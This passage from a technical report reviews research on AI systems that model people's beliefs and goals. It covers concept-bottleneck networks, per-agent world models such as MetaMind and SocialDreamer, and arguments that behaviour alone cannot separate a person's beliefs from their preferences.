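A network with this bottleneck might predict better only because it was trained on extra labels. Doering and colleagues therefore trained a matched control with the same encoders, labels and losses. The control also estimates desires and beliefs, but its goal head receives the encoders' unnamed summaries instead of those estimates. The table gives the percentage of destinations each model predicted correctly for familiar agents with patterns of false belief that were absent from its training data.

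| Model | Half the path | Full path |
|---|---|---|
| Current path only | 25.8 | 42.5 |
| Current path and earlier trips, no labels | 26.3 | 41.3 |
| Matched control: same labels, no bottleneck | 28.5 | 43.6 |
| Bottleneck | 34.4 | 51.9 |
| Informed Bayesian model | 34.0 | 94.4 |

The informed Bayesian model is an inverse planner that already assumes agents take nearly shortest routes. Its large lead at the end of the path is weak evidence that it infers desires or beliefs better, because by then the agent has arrived and the last point is its destination. The neural networks average over all the points on the path, so the last one has little effect on their predictions. Halfway along, when the destination is still uncertain, the bottleneck and Bayesian models perform about equally well.

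The bottleneck's lead over the control is also less certain than it appears in the table. In another comparison on familiar patterns of belief, with five training runs of each model, the control scored 25.3 per cent and the bottleneck 19.6. When agents had more false beliefs, the two were nearly equal, at 30.2 and 30.5. Doering and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not always predict better, and that its distinctive benefit is that people can edit its desires and beliefs. Editing the control's estimates, like editing ToMnet's belief output, does not change its prediction.

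### Editing a desire and editing a belief

To test the desire channel, the researchers stopped each trip halfway and replaced the agent's estimated preferences with a profile typical of a different desire, leaving the beliefs and path unchanged. If the agent had been going to class, they might substitute a profile for getting food. Profiles averaged from the network's own estimates raised the predicted probability of the new category by about 15 percentage points for familiar agents and 14 for new ones. Hand-made profiles, which put all the weight on the category's four destinations, raised it by about 34 and 33 points. Predictions shifted in the expected direction for nearly every pair of categories.

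One test of the belief channel used trips to one of the agent's favourite destinations, with that destination marked as closed and the others in its category as open. In the simulator, an agent never walks to a place it believes is closed, so the probability of the original destination should have fallen to zero. It fell by only 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones, and the alternatives in the same category gained about half a point.

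Even this small effect is uncertain for familiar agents, because the trips came from only 15 agents. When the researchers treated each agent as a single data point, the effect was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.052), while the drop for new agents remained significant.

A tougher test compared the edited network's predictions with the behaviour of a simulated agent given the same edited desire or belief. The network's top prediction matched the agent's new destination in 9 to 22 per cent of cases after a desire edit and 6 to 9 per cent after a belief edit. Random guessing among the 24 destinations would be right about 4 per cent of the time. The test also included destinations that were not favourites. With the usual small number of false beliefs, marking the destination as closed slightly raised its predicted probability, by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

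### A belief channel that does little

The belief estimates are weak. The network classified 76 per cent of all belief entries correctly, but answering "open" every time would have scored about 86 per cent. Doering and colleagues therefore prefer the F1 score for closed entries, which combines the share of the network's "closed" answers that are right with the share of the agent's closed beliefs that it finds. The network scored 33 per cent. Answering "open" every time would score zero, as they point out, but answering "closed" every time would score about 24 per cent.

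They attribute the low score mainly to the shortage of false beliefs in the training data. In further runs, F1 rose from 39 per cent with the usual number of false beliefs to 52 per cent with more. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the score for always answering "closed" would also have risen, from 24 to about 46 per cent.

The goal head also seems to depend very little on what a particular agent believes. Removing the belief channel and retraining the network changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, whereas removing the desire channel lowered it substantially. Shuffling the belief estimates changed the predictions even less than marking every destination as open.

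There are several likely reasons. False beliefs are rare, so ignoring them reduces average accuracy only slightly. The belief estimates are also unreliable, so training for accuracy would teach the network to discount them. And an agent that thinks a café is closed is already walking somewhere else, so the goal head can infer the destination from the current path without using the belief channel. Training also favoured predicting destinations over predicting beliefs. F1 for closed entries peaked at 40 per cent early on and then declined, and the researchers kept the version of the network that predicted destinations best.

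An overseer could easily misread such a channel. Suppose the display shows "thinks the café is closed: 0.8". The overseer changes the value to 0.1, sees that the predicted destination stays the same, and concludes that the closure doesn't matter to this person. But the edit shows only that the goal head gives the entry little weight. The person might still go straight to the café if someone told her it was open.

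A more accurate display of the belief estimates also would not show whether the system uses them. In the five-run comparison, the control's belief estimates had an F1 of 39.9 per cent and the bottleneck's had 39.2 per cent, so the two displays would be about equally accurate.

Other bottlenecks also have some variables that matter far less than the rest. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing policy that assigns each position to a learned concept. The researchers replaced the policy's moves with random ones whenever a given concept was active. This cut the win rate from 100 to 52 per cent for one concept, but by less than 5 percentage points for 60 of the 64 concepts tested.

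A designer could keep only the concepts that matter most to decisions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method for choosing these concepts, then corrects some of them while the policy runs. Reward after correction was 87 per cent higher than with any alternative method in MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks, but only 0.5 per cent higher in the video game Boxing. In a model of people, however, such a rule could remove an important variable. A designer who judged variables by average accuracy might well cut the campus network's belief channel, which is the only place where an overseer could record that a particular person is mistaken.

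### Beliefs without labels

Real records of where people go don't label their beliefs and desires, so Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence. Past destinations can stand in for desires. For beliefs, they suggest looking for people who change their route only after an operator announces a disruption, which indicates when those people learned of it. They expect this evidence to be noisy for any one person but perhaps useful across many.

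Other designs don't use labels. For their earlier network, HiVAE, Doering and colleagues propose training tasks that would encourage each layer to match its name. For example, trips to the same goal should produce similar representations in the desire layer, and the belief layer should predict visible features of the surroundings. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets teams of game-playing agents learn their own concepts, which must retain enough information to reconstruct what each agent observes. People still have to work out what the concepts mean afterwards. Each concept also passes on a whole vector, which can carry more information than whether the concept is present.

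Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, keep the names but drop the labels. They model residents' decisions during real wildfires with a list of yes-or-no beliefs, such as "My home is in danger":

p(actions, beliefs | observations) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | bₜ) · p(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The resident's beliefs at each step, bₜ, depend on the previous beliefs and on new information, oₜ, such as an evacuation order. The model also learns which beliefs tend to occur together. The action aₜ depends only on the beliefs, so this is a stricter bottleneck than the campus network's. But the formula has no variable for what the resident wants. If one family stays to protect its animals and another stays because it thinks the fire will miss, the model has to attribute both decisions to beliefs.

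Without labels, a belief can also end up reversed. The model could use "yes" to mean that the home is safe and "no" to mean that it is in danger, and its predictions would stay the same if the second step reversed the answers too. An overseer would then read the opposite of what the variable meant. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have a language model produce one embedding for a resident who already held the belief and another for one who did not. The closer the resident's current embedding is to the first relative to the second, the higher the model's starting score for "yes". Training then adds a learned correction, which could in principle outweigh the starting score. The direction of the label therefore depends on how the language model represents the sentence, and an overseer would still need to ask some residents what they had believed.

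## World models that keep a separate state for each agent

A concept bottleneck predicts what a person will do next. An assistant deciding whether to warn a customer about a cancelled train also needs to predict what she will do with and without the warning. Those predictions come from its world model, which can treat the customer either as part of the environment or as an agent with her own goal and beliefs.

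### People as scenery and people as agents

The first kind of world model has a single state, s, for everything. It predicts the next state, s′, from s and the assistant's action, a:

P(s′ | s, a)

Such a model may learn that rebookings often follow cancellation emails, much as it may learn that delays often follow snow, without representing why anyone rebooks. Fei and Zhao (2026) object in *Mental World Modeling* that people act on hidden mental states, so a model that tracks only the physical scene "predicts the wrong action for the right-looking scene".

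The second kind stores a goal, a belief and a predicted next action for each person. Suppose the assistant is about to email the woman about her cancelled train, and her brother has promised to meet her at the station. If she is agent 1 and he is agent 2, the prediction splits into five terms:

P(w′, b₁′, b₂′, u₁, u₂ | w, b₁, b₂, g₁, g₂, a) =

P(b₁′ | b₁, o₁) · P(u₁ | b₁′, g₁) (the woman)

· P(b₂′ | b₂, o₂) · P(u₂ | b₂′, g₂) (her brother)

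· P(w′ | w, a, u₁, u₂) (trains, bookings and the station)

Here w is the physical state, g a goal, b a belief and u a person's next action. Each person's observation, o, depends on w and on what the assistant has just done. A prime marks a value after the assistant has acted. To see what the system expects of the woman, an overseer would read her goal, updated belief and predicted action in the first line.

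Suppose the model gives her a 0.8 chance of reading the email and a 0.9 chance of taking an earlier train if she does. It then predicts a 0.72 chance that she does both. A model without separate terms might also predict 0.72. But if only half of such customers switched trains, an overseer of the factored model could check whether the others had left the email unopened, which would mean the model was wrong about their beliefs, or had read it and preferred to travel late, which would mean it was wrong about their goals.

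The brother gets no email, so his belief should stay the same, and the model should predict that he will turn up at the old time. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SocialDreamer* that a model with one undivided state may attribute information to people who could not have it. Such a model might predict that the brother already knows about the change, and the assistant would then have no reason to suggest telling him.

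Interactive POMDPs have a similar structure, but people have to write their equations by hand. Newer systems learn the terms from experience or use a language model to estimate them.

### How MetaMind learns about others from itself

Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, describe a world model that learns to infer mental states by studying its own behaviour. At first, each agent trains alone and learns to do four things:

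1. A belief encoder combines the agent's observation with its own goal, which is a learned vector, to produce a belief: bₜ = B(oₜ, g). This "belief" is also a vector, which summarises the situation, and not a list of probabilities.
2. A forward model predicts the next belief from the current belief, action and goal: b̃ₜ₊₁ = D(bₜ, aₜ, g). To plan, the agent imagines many sequences of actions, estimates the reward from each and carries out the first action of the best one.
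3. Two inverse predictors work backwards from behaviour. One infers the goal from past actions, ĝₜ = Ψ(a₍<ₜ₎, ĝₜ₋₁), and the other infers the belief from the current action and the inferred goal, b̂ₜ = Ω(aₜ, ĝₜ). Training compares both with the agent's actual goal and belief.
4. A check feeds the inferred belief and goal into the agent's policy, π, and penalises any difference between the action that comes out and the one the agent took: ‖π(b̂ₜ, ĝₜ) − aₜ‖².

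The agent then joins a team and applies the inverse predictors to its teammates' actions as if those actions were its own. Wang and colleagues call this analogical inference. The agent infers each teammate's goal and belief, then runs them through its own forward model and policy to predict what that teammate will do. The agent has a record of its own mental states, so nobody has to label them. Rabinowitz and colleagues had suggested this source of training data for ToMnet's successors but warned that it might be biased.

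Wang and colleagues include the check because different mental states can explain the same behaviour. The check rules out any state that would have led to a different action, but it can't distinguish between states that lead to the same action. The belief predictor also has no input for what the other agent could see. PIP-ToM could use a record of whether the customer had opened the cancellation notice, whereas MetaMind would have to infer her belief from her movements alone.

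### Separate but unlabelled

MetaMind keeps its representations of different agents more strictly separate than most systems do. Its inverse predictors use one 128-number vector for each teammate's goal and another for its belief, so an overseer can find a particular teammate's vectors, delete them or replace them with another teammate's, and see what changes.

Like ToMnet's embeddings, those numbers have no human-readable labels. An overseer can tell whose belief a vector represents but can't read from it that, for example, the teammate thinks the enemy is to the north. A designer who gives each agent a separate state therefore still has to work to make those states legible.

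MetaMind also merges the vectors for all teammates into one "collective belief" before it plans. Training pushes this merged vector towards the agent's own next belief. If an overseer edits one teammate's belief, the edit affects the plan only through this learned merging step, which may give that teammate's belief little weight.

### Results in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the map. They report a win rate 54 per cent higher than that of existing decentralised world models, which do not pool all the agents' information during training. They compare MetaMind with one such model, DCWMC, whose agents exchange learned messages. The published win rates on the 13 maps average about 83 per cent for MetaMind and 57 per cent for DCWMC, a relative gain of 47 per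 cent, so the 54 per cent figure presumably comes from a different average. MARIE, a world model that pools information during training, averages 81 per cent and beats MetaMind on four maps.

MetaMind's advantage over MARIE was much larger when the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a separate training run. After a little experience with the new team, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 62.7 per cent across eight maps, against 25.9 per cent for MARIE. The paper reports this as a 2.4-fold improvement in few-shot generalisation. This result is more relevant to an assistant, which constantly works with people who were not part of its training.

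These results are weak evidence that MetaMind infers goals correctly. Wang and colleagues report the number of goal categories for 12 of the maps, and nine of these have only one category. On the other three, the number of categories equals the number of unit types, so a "goal" there may be little more than a unit's role. They did not test a version of MetaMind without the inferred states or compare the inferred beliefs with the teammates' own belief vectors, which the software could have supplied.

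### When the goal theorem applies

Wang and colleagues also prove that MetaMind can identify another agent's goal under certain conditions. The proof assumes a codebook, a list of learned goal vectors that includes the true one. For each goal g in the codebook, MetaMind infers a belief from the current action, moves it forward one step, predicts the next action and subtracts the prediction from what the agent actually did:

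φₜ(g) = aₜ₊₁ − π(D(Ω(aₜ, g), aₜ, g), g)

For each goal, it combines the errors from the whole observation period into one vector, then picks the goal with the shortest vector. The theorem guarantees that this choice is right if δ < γ/2, where δ is an upper limit on the length of the true goal's error vector and γ is the smallest distance between that vector and any other goal's error vector.

This is because the true goal's error is at most δ, while a wrong goal's error is at least γ − δ, which is greater than δ whenever γ is more than twice δ. For example, if δ is 1 and γ is 3, the true goal's error is at most 1 and every other goal's is at least 2. If δ is still 1 but γ is only 1.5, a wrong goal could have an error of 0.5 and be chosen over the true goal.

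According to the theorem, MetaMind can recover another agent's goal only up to an equivalent encoding. Two agents may store the same task as different vectors, so MetaMind can identify the task but not the other agent's own vector for it. That would be enough for an overseer, who wants to know what the agent is trying to do, but someone would still have to name each codebook entry.

The condition on δ is more restrictive. δ grows as the two agents differ more in their policies or forward models, and as the belief MetaMind infers gets further from the one the other agent holds. The theorem therefore guarantees that MetaMind infers the right goal only when the inferred belief is already close enough to the other agent's actual belief, and it guarantees nothing about the inferred belief.

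Watching for longer does not necessarily help. A second theorem gives a sufficient observation time, which rises roughly with the square of δ, but δ also accumulates over time. If the other agent differs from MetaMind by the same amount at every step, δ and the theorem's lower limit on the separation between goals both grow with the square root of the observation time, so the ratio between them does not improve.

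### Assuming that others are like oneself

MetaMind depends on the assumption that other agents act much as it would with the same goal and belief. Earlier work made the same assumption. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent whose policy takes a goal as an input. To infer another player's hidden goal, the agent searches for the input that would make its own policy most likely to produce that player's actions. Agents that used these estimates learned better policies in both cooperative and adversarial games. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) writes the assumption as two approximations:

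R_self ≈ R_other

π_self ≈ π_other

R is the reward function and π is again the policy. The paper uses these approximations in place of a working theory of mind, which it leaves to future research.

People make a similar assumption, and it misleads them. According to *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices*, the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place predicts egocentric bias, in which people who do not adjust their own perspective enough judge others to be more like themselves than they are. *It's Not You, It's Me*, a review of research on perspective-taking, reports that people overestimate how much others share their opinions, their valuations of objects and even their thirst.

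The bias also affects judgements about false beliefs. *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* describes a task in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and then rearranges the containers. Some adult participants learn only that the violin is now in "another container", while others learn that it is in the red one. All estimate how likely Vicki is to look in each container. Vicki knows the same amount in both versions, but participants' own knowledge of the violin's location can bias their estimates.

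An assistant may have less in common with a customer than two people have with each other. Suppose the assistant checks the live timetable before every journey, and a customer sets out for a cancelled train. The assistant's own policy would choose that action only if the goal were to arrive late, so it might infer that the customer wants to arrive late. Checking whether this goal would produce the customer's action would not reveal the mistake, because the check also uses the assistant's policy.

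People can partly correct egocentric bias. *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* reports less bias when people take another person's perspective than when they follow a rule. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* finds that practice can remove the bias from manual responses in a visual task, but leaves open whether this would extend to judgements about preferences, opinions and emotions.

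MetaMind adjusts to a new partner by retraining its belief predictor on the partner's recent actions. The training target is the output of a slowly updated copy of the same predictor, so retraining makes successive inferences consistent with one another but does not compare them with what the partner believes.

### Mental states written as text

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, store each agent's state in words instead. Their format, S³AP, divides a story into time steps and records the state of the environment and each agent's observations and actions at each step. The observations include "introspective" ones, such as beliefs, goals and emotions. In Sally's story, the entry for Anne moving the marble would record that the marble is in the box, that Anne sees the whole scene and that Sally sees none of it. Zhou and colleagues chose the format partly because people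 can audit it directly, unlike embeddings.

A language model converts the story into this record without seeing the question. A second language model then receives the story, the record and the question. The table shows the percentage of questions that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, answered correctly. The last column is the average gain, in percentage points, across all the models tested.

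| Benchmark | o1 with the story | o1 with story and record | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 95.2 | 98.5 | 5.2 |
| ParaToMi | 83.5 | 93.2 | 6.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 87.0 | 88.0 | 2.2 |
| FANToM | 41.5 | 62.3 | 11.1 |
| MMToM-QA | 72.5 | 78.5 | 3.0 |

ToMi and its reworded version, ParaToMi, use stories like Sally's. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. The record improved results for 30 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, although the average gain on Hi-ToM was too small to distinguish from zero.

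The benefit came from the record's content, not its computer-readable layout. On 100 ParaToMi questions, o1 scored 88 per cent without the record, 91 per cent with it and 92 per cent with the same information as a bulleted list. The model that answers best does not always write the best records. The smaller o3-mini scored lower than o1 on ParaToMi by itself, yet its records raised o1's score to 94.3 per cent, more than o1's own records did.

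Readable records can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 questions that o1 got wrong using its own records, and found that 80 per cent of the errors came from misrepresenting the social situation. An overseer could find many such errors by comparing the record with the story. But correcting the record may not change the answer, because the model that answers the question also receives the story and can answer from the story alone.

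### From answering questions to choosing actions

Zhou and colleagues also used the format to help language models choose what to say. In their method, Foresee and Act, an agent drafts an action, a language model serving as the world model predicts the next social state, and the agent revises its draft. They tested it on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of role-plays in which each character has a private goal. A judge scores how well the agent achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores rose by up to 18 per cent, though some pairings of agent and world model did no better or got worse.

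SocialDreamer extends this method by keeping several hypotheses about the other participants, each with a probability. For each possible action, it predicts what the others would notice and think, how they would then reply, and the resulting state. After the actual reply, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose an assistant assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that a customer wants the cheapest train and that she wants to arrive by eight. It offers a late train, and she asks for something earlier. If the chance of that reply was 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second, the probability that she wants to arrive by eight rises from 0.5 to 0.875. The assistant has learned about her goal from her response to its own action, which a passive observer could not do.

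On SOTOPIA-hard, SocialDreamer scored 4.49 for achieving its goals, against 3.58 for Foresee and Act and 3.44 for the same language model answering directly. Its score fell to 4.21 without the Bayesian update, and to 3.93 when it also stopped predicting replies. SocialDreamer closed 35 of 45 bargaining deals, compared with 17 for Foresee and Act, but partly by making concessions, and it had the lowest score of the three for financial benefit. The goal scores do not measure whether the hypotheses were correct. Researchers could test accuracy more directly by comparing SocialDreamer's estimate of each character's private goal with the written goal.

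### The proposal for a distinct "mental world model"

Meta's researchers and others argue that the mental part of a world model should be a separate component. One practical reason, according to Fung and colleagues, is that a system that represents a user's goals can offer help before the user asks. They add that coaching someone through a physical task requires understanding the surroundings, whereas tutoring depends mainly on modelling the learner's mind.

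In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review from the Chinese technology company ZTE, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue for separate physical and mental models because the two have to represent different things. A physical model tracks properties such as position and material, and predicts how actions change them. It doesn't represent how a person's observations affect what they do. It can predict where a cup will be after someone picks it up, but not whether the person means to drink from it or hand it to a guest. The two models still have to exchange information, because someone who believes the cup is on the table usually formed that belief by looking at the table.

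The physical half of this programme is much further along. Fung and colleagues describe a Meta system, V-JEPA 2-AC, that plans a robot's movements using a learned model of what the robot's camera will see. For the mental half, they list what the model would contain and describe a way to generate test questions about beliefs. They leave belief tracking that learns from social feedback to future work. Liu and colleagues find that most research covers single elements, such as beliefs, without modelling how beliefs, emotions and goals affect one another. They also find that most tests use static text, which can't show how a robot or a pair of smart glasses would handle a live conversation.

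Several other designs are mainly proposals. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes dividing a world model's internal state into one part for the environment and another for a teammate, but only as a concept. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that systems keep revisable hypotheses about a user's beliefs, intentions and emotions, and illustrates this with an example interaction. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) also saves an estimate of mental states at each step of an interaction, along with the action and dialogue, for use as training data.

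The working systems can do less than the term "world model" may suggest. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predictors, which look one step ahead, from simulators, which can compare longer sequences of actions. Foresee and Act and the tested version of SocialDreamer look only one exchange ahead, and both prompt existing language models instead of using a model trained on how people's mental states change. MetaMind learns its own dynamics and usually predicts 15 steps ahead, but only in StarCraft.

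A system can also predict people's responses well without representing their minds. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to list the likely replies to an action, with a probability and expected outcomes for each. In their example, a buyer has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a price of $90 and a 90 per cent chance of accepting $80. The seller should ask for $80, because the expected revenue is $72, compared with $54 at a price of $90.

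Pham and colleagues' model had the best average result on 13 of 15 measures across five environments, ahead of Foresee and Act on nearly all of them. The comparison does not isolate the value of representing mental states, because their model was trained on thousands of simulated interactions and Foresee and Act had no such training. Still, a company that cares only about sales might reasonably choose the model without mental states. If it did, an overseer could see that the buyer has a 40 per cent chance of walking away from the $90 offer, but not whether the buyer can't afford it or wrongly believes another shop is cheaper.

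## Why behaviour alone does not settle which variable is a belief and which a goal

A buyer who turns down a price because she can't afford it behaves just like one who wrongly believes another shop is cheaper. Likewise, in the café example, wanting coffee and thinking the café is closed predicts the woman's walk exactly as well as wanting tea and thinking it is open, and watching her repeat the walk any number of times would not show which explanation is right.

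To break the tie, the observer needs a situation where the two explanations predict different actions. Suppose she comes to a kiosk that is plainly open and sells both drinks, and the observer assumes a 0.9 probability that she buys the one she wants. If she buys coffee, the mistaken coffee drinker becomes nine times as likely as the tea drinker who thinks the café is open, and the total probability that she wants coffee rises from 0.54 to 0.91.

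Statisticians call a hidden variable identifiable if enough data would determine its value. The kiosk makes the woman's goal identifiable only because the observer assumes that people usually buy what they want. Without some assumption about how her choices relate to her wants, the observer would learn nothing from the kiosk either.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has had this problem from the start. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives two familiar examples: a reward function that scores everything the same makes all behaviour optimal, and rescaling the rewards does not change what an optimal agent does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a more serious problem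 that arises when the observer does not know how rational the person is.

They define a person's policy, π, as the action the person would take in every possible situation. A planner, p, is whatever turns the person's reward function, R, into that policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's reasoning and errors, including false beliefs. In the café example, one pair combines a reward for coffee with a planner that includes the false belief that the café is closed, and another combines a reward for tea with a planner that includes the true belief that it is open.

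Armstrong and Mindermann then assume an observer who knows how the world works and knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help. Every reward function is still compatible with π, because for any reward function R, we can choose the planner that ignores R and outputs π. An assistant that tried to serve the person could therefore do great harm. Whatever it does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

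Results of this kind usually lose their force once researchers add a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor. Most of the paper argues that simplicity does not help here. Its measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and some absurd pairs turn out to be very short. Suppose the woman at the café door can walk on or go in, and her policy is to walk on. Three such pairs fit:

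| Planner | Rule | Reward for walking on | Reward for going in | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Walk on, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing |
| Greedy | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She does what she least wants to do |

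The same methods work for a policy that covers a lifetime of choices. An assistant that accepted the greedy pair would conclude that the woman who arrived at ten had wanted to arrive at ten, while one that accepted the anti-greedy pair would try to stop her from doing nearly everything she does.

These pairs are short because any program that contains a pair that fits the behaviour can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so each is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. The true pair also has a mirror image, (−p, −R), in which the rewards are reversed and the planner reverses them back. This pair produces the same behaviour and its program is hardly longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

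Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the woman never makes a mistake. A realistic pair would have to include how large each kind of mistake is. For example, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes.

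This is the weakest step, because the true pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, which itself comes from a complicated brain. But the observer would still have to rule out the mirror image and absurd pairs of almost the same length. Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table but admit mixtures of them.

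Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help separate their beliefs from their goals. In an example from an appendix to the paper, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. Her action is the same in both cases because her beliefs differ along with her goals. Anyone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which case it was, because it would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that was above 50 per cent, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if a variable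 with a name like "chance of winning" represents what its name suggests.

### Swapping the labels

Armstrong takes up that condition in the essay *Learning human preferences*, which separates three kinds of knowledge about an agent. "Black-box" knowledge covers what the agent would do in any situation. "White-box" knowledge adds the agent's algorithm, including its unlabelled modules and the connections between them. "Structured white-box" knowledge adds a label for each module, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector".

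Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing among them, but it is a poor guide for deciding which parts of an algorithm to tag as "beliefs" and which as "preferences". In the essay's diagram, observations feed a "beliefs" module and a "preferences" module, and both feed the action selector. Swapping the two tags leaves the diagram's shape unchanged, and it fits the algorithm as well as before. The wildfire model of Chen and colleagues has a small version of the same problem, since its yes-or-no beliefs could end up reversed.

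The boundaries between the modules can also move. If the action selector expands to include almost all the computation, the "beliefs" and "preferences" modules only pass information along. This division is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler to describe than a sensible one because nobody has to specify where the boundaries lie. If the "preferences" module expands instead and leaves the selector with little to do, the result is the greedy or the anti-greedy planner.

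One reader replied to Armstrong that useful abstractions tend to be shared. A program built from reusable parts is shorter than one full of copied code, and the boundaries between parts add little length. In a description of a hockey match, separating what each team wants from how it plays makes it much easier to explain what happens when the teams change ends. If people find the idea of preferences useful for prediction, an AI system probably will too. Armstrong answered that the way of dividing a program that makes it shortest is unlikely to be the one that best isolates preferences. He argued that people find the idea of preferences simple because they already have a theory of mind, and that a system without one might not. But he accepted that such a system might also find it simple, and thought it worth running experiments to settle the question.

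Another reader doubted that preferences have to be part of the system, and suggested that they might instead be a function of the whole system that only observers compute. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. Separately, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would be no help without another function to extract the brain's beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

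If that is right, nothing inside the customer corresponds exactly to the assistant's entry for her goal, and checking the entry's accuracy means asking which summary of her is most useful. The assistant's own variables are an easier case because its designer can decide what each one is for and build the rest of the system to use it that way, as in inverse planners. The designer still needs some source of truth about the customer to set their values.

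### Assumptions that would break the tie

People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. A module that models people needs such assumptions too, and an overseer needs to know what they are.

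The most common assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any method for inferring rewards must assume a specific relationship between rewards and behaviour, such as the softmax rule. A wrong assumption can produce great confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant assumes that a customer picks her preferred train out of two nine times in ten, but she always taps the first one on the list and would rather have the other. Starting from even odds, the assistant will favour the wrong train by 729 to 1 after three bookings.

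Designers sometimes assume something about an agent's beliefs for convenience. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the joint inference of goals and beliefs, then simplifies it by assuming the agent knows its environment perfectly, so its beliefs always match the true state. An observer who made the same assumption and knew the café was open would have no row in the table for a woman who thought it was closed.

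Watching people in more varied situations can help. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments, much as the kiosk does, and show that this can remove all the uncertainty except what comes from rescaling and similar changes. But they assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment. If the planner is unknown, new environments need not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in all of them. The theorem that Wang and colleagues proved for MetaMind requires wrong goals to predict clearly different behaviour.

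An agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs, even when the agent is optimal and the observer knows its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one turns out for its usual patients, whose blood pressure varies. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. The table gives the average benefit each model predicts, calculated from the example's equations.

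| Causal model | Usual patients: treatment A | Usual patients: treatment B | With the second drug: treatment A | With the second drug: treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system that has learned Model 1 will give the new patients treatment B, and one that has learned Model 2 will give them treatment A. Nothing in its past behaviour shows which model it has. Bellot and colleagues also derive a test for when the observer can rule out a decision. Roughly, this is more likely if the new condition was already common in the data. Behaviour is therefore harder to predict in unusual circumstances, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

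Most inverse reinforcement learning methods avoid part of the difficulty by giving the observer information about the environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) mentions some partial exceptions, but none that tries to infer an agent's whole mental state from its policy alone.

Armstrong's essay proposes a different kind of assumption, that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. This would rule out the swapped tags, because new information should alter the "beliefs" module far more than the other one. The campus simulation used an extreme version of this assumption, in which each pedestrian's preferences never changed. The assumption is often reasonable for a rail customer, because she can learn of a cancellation in a second and still want to be at dinner by eight. But some beliefs last for decades, and some desires, such as hunger, pass within the hour. If a woman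 has wrongly thought for years that the café shuts at noon, applying this rule would lead to her belief being mistaken for a dislike of its coffee.

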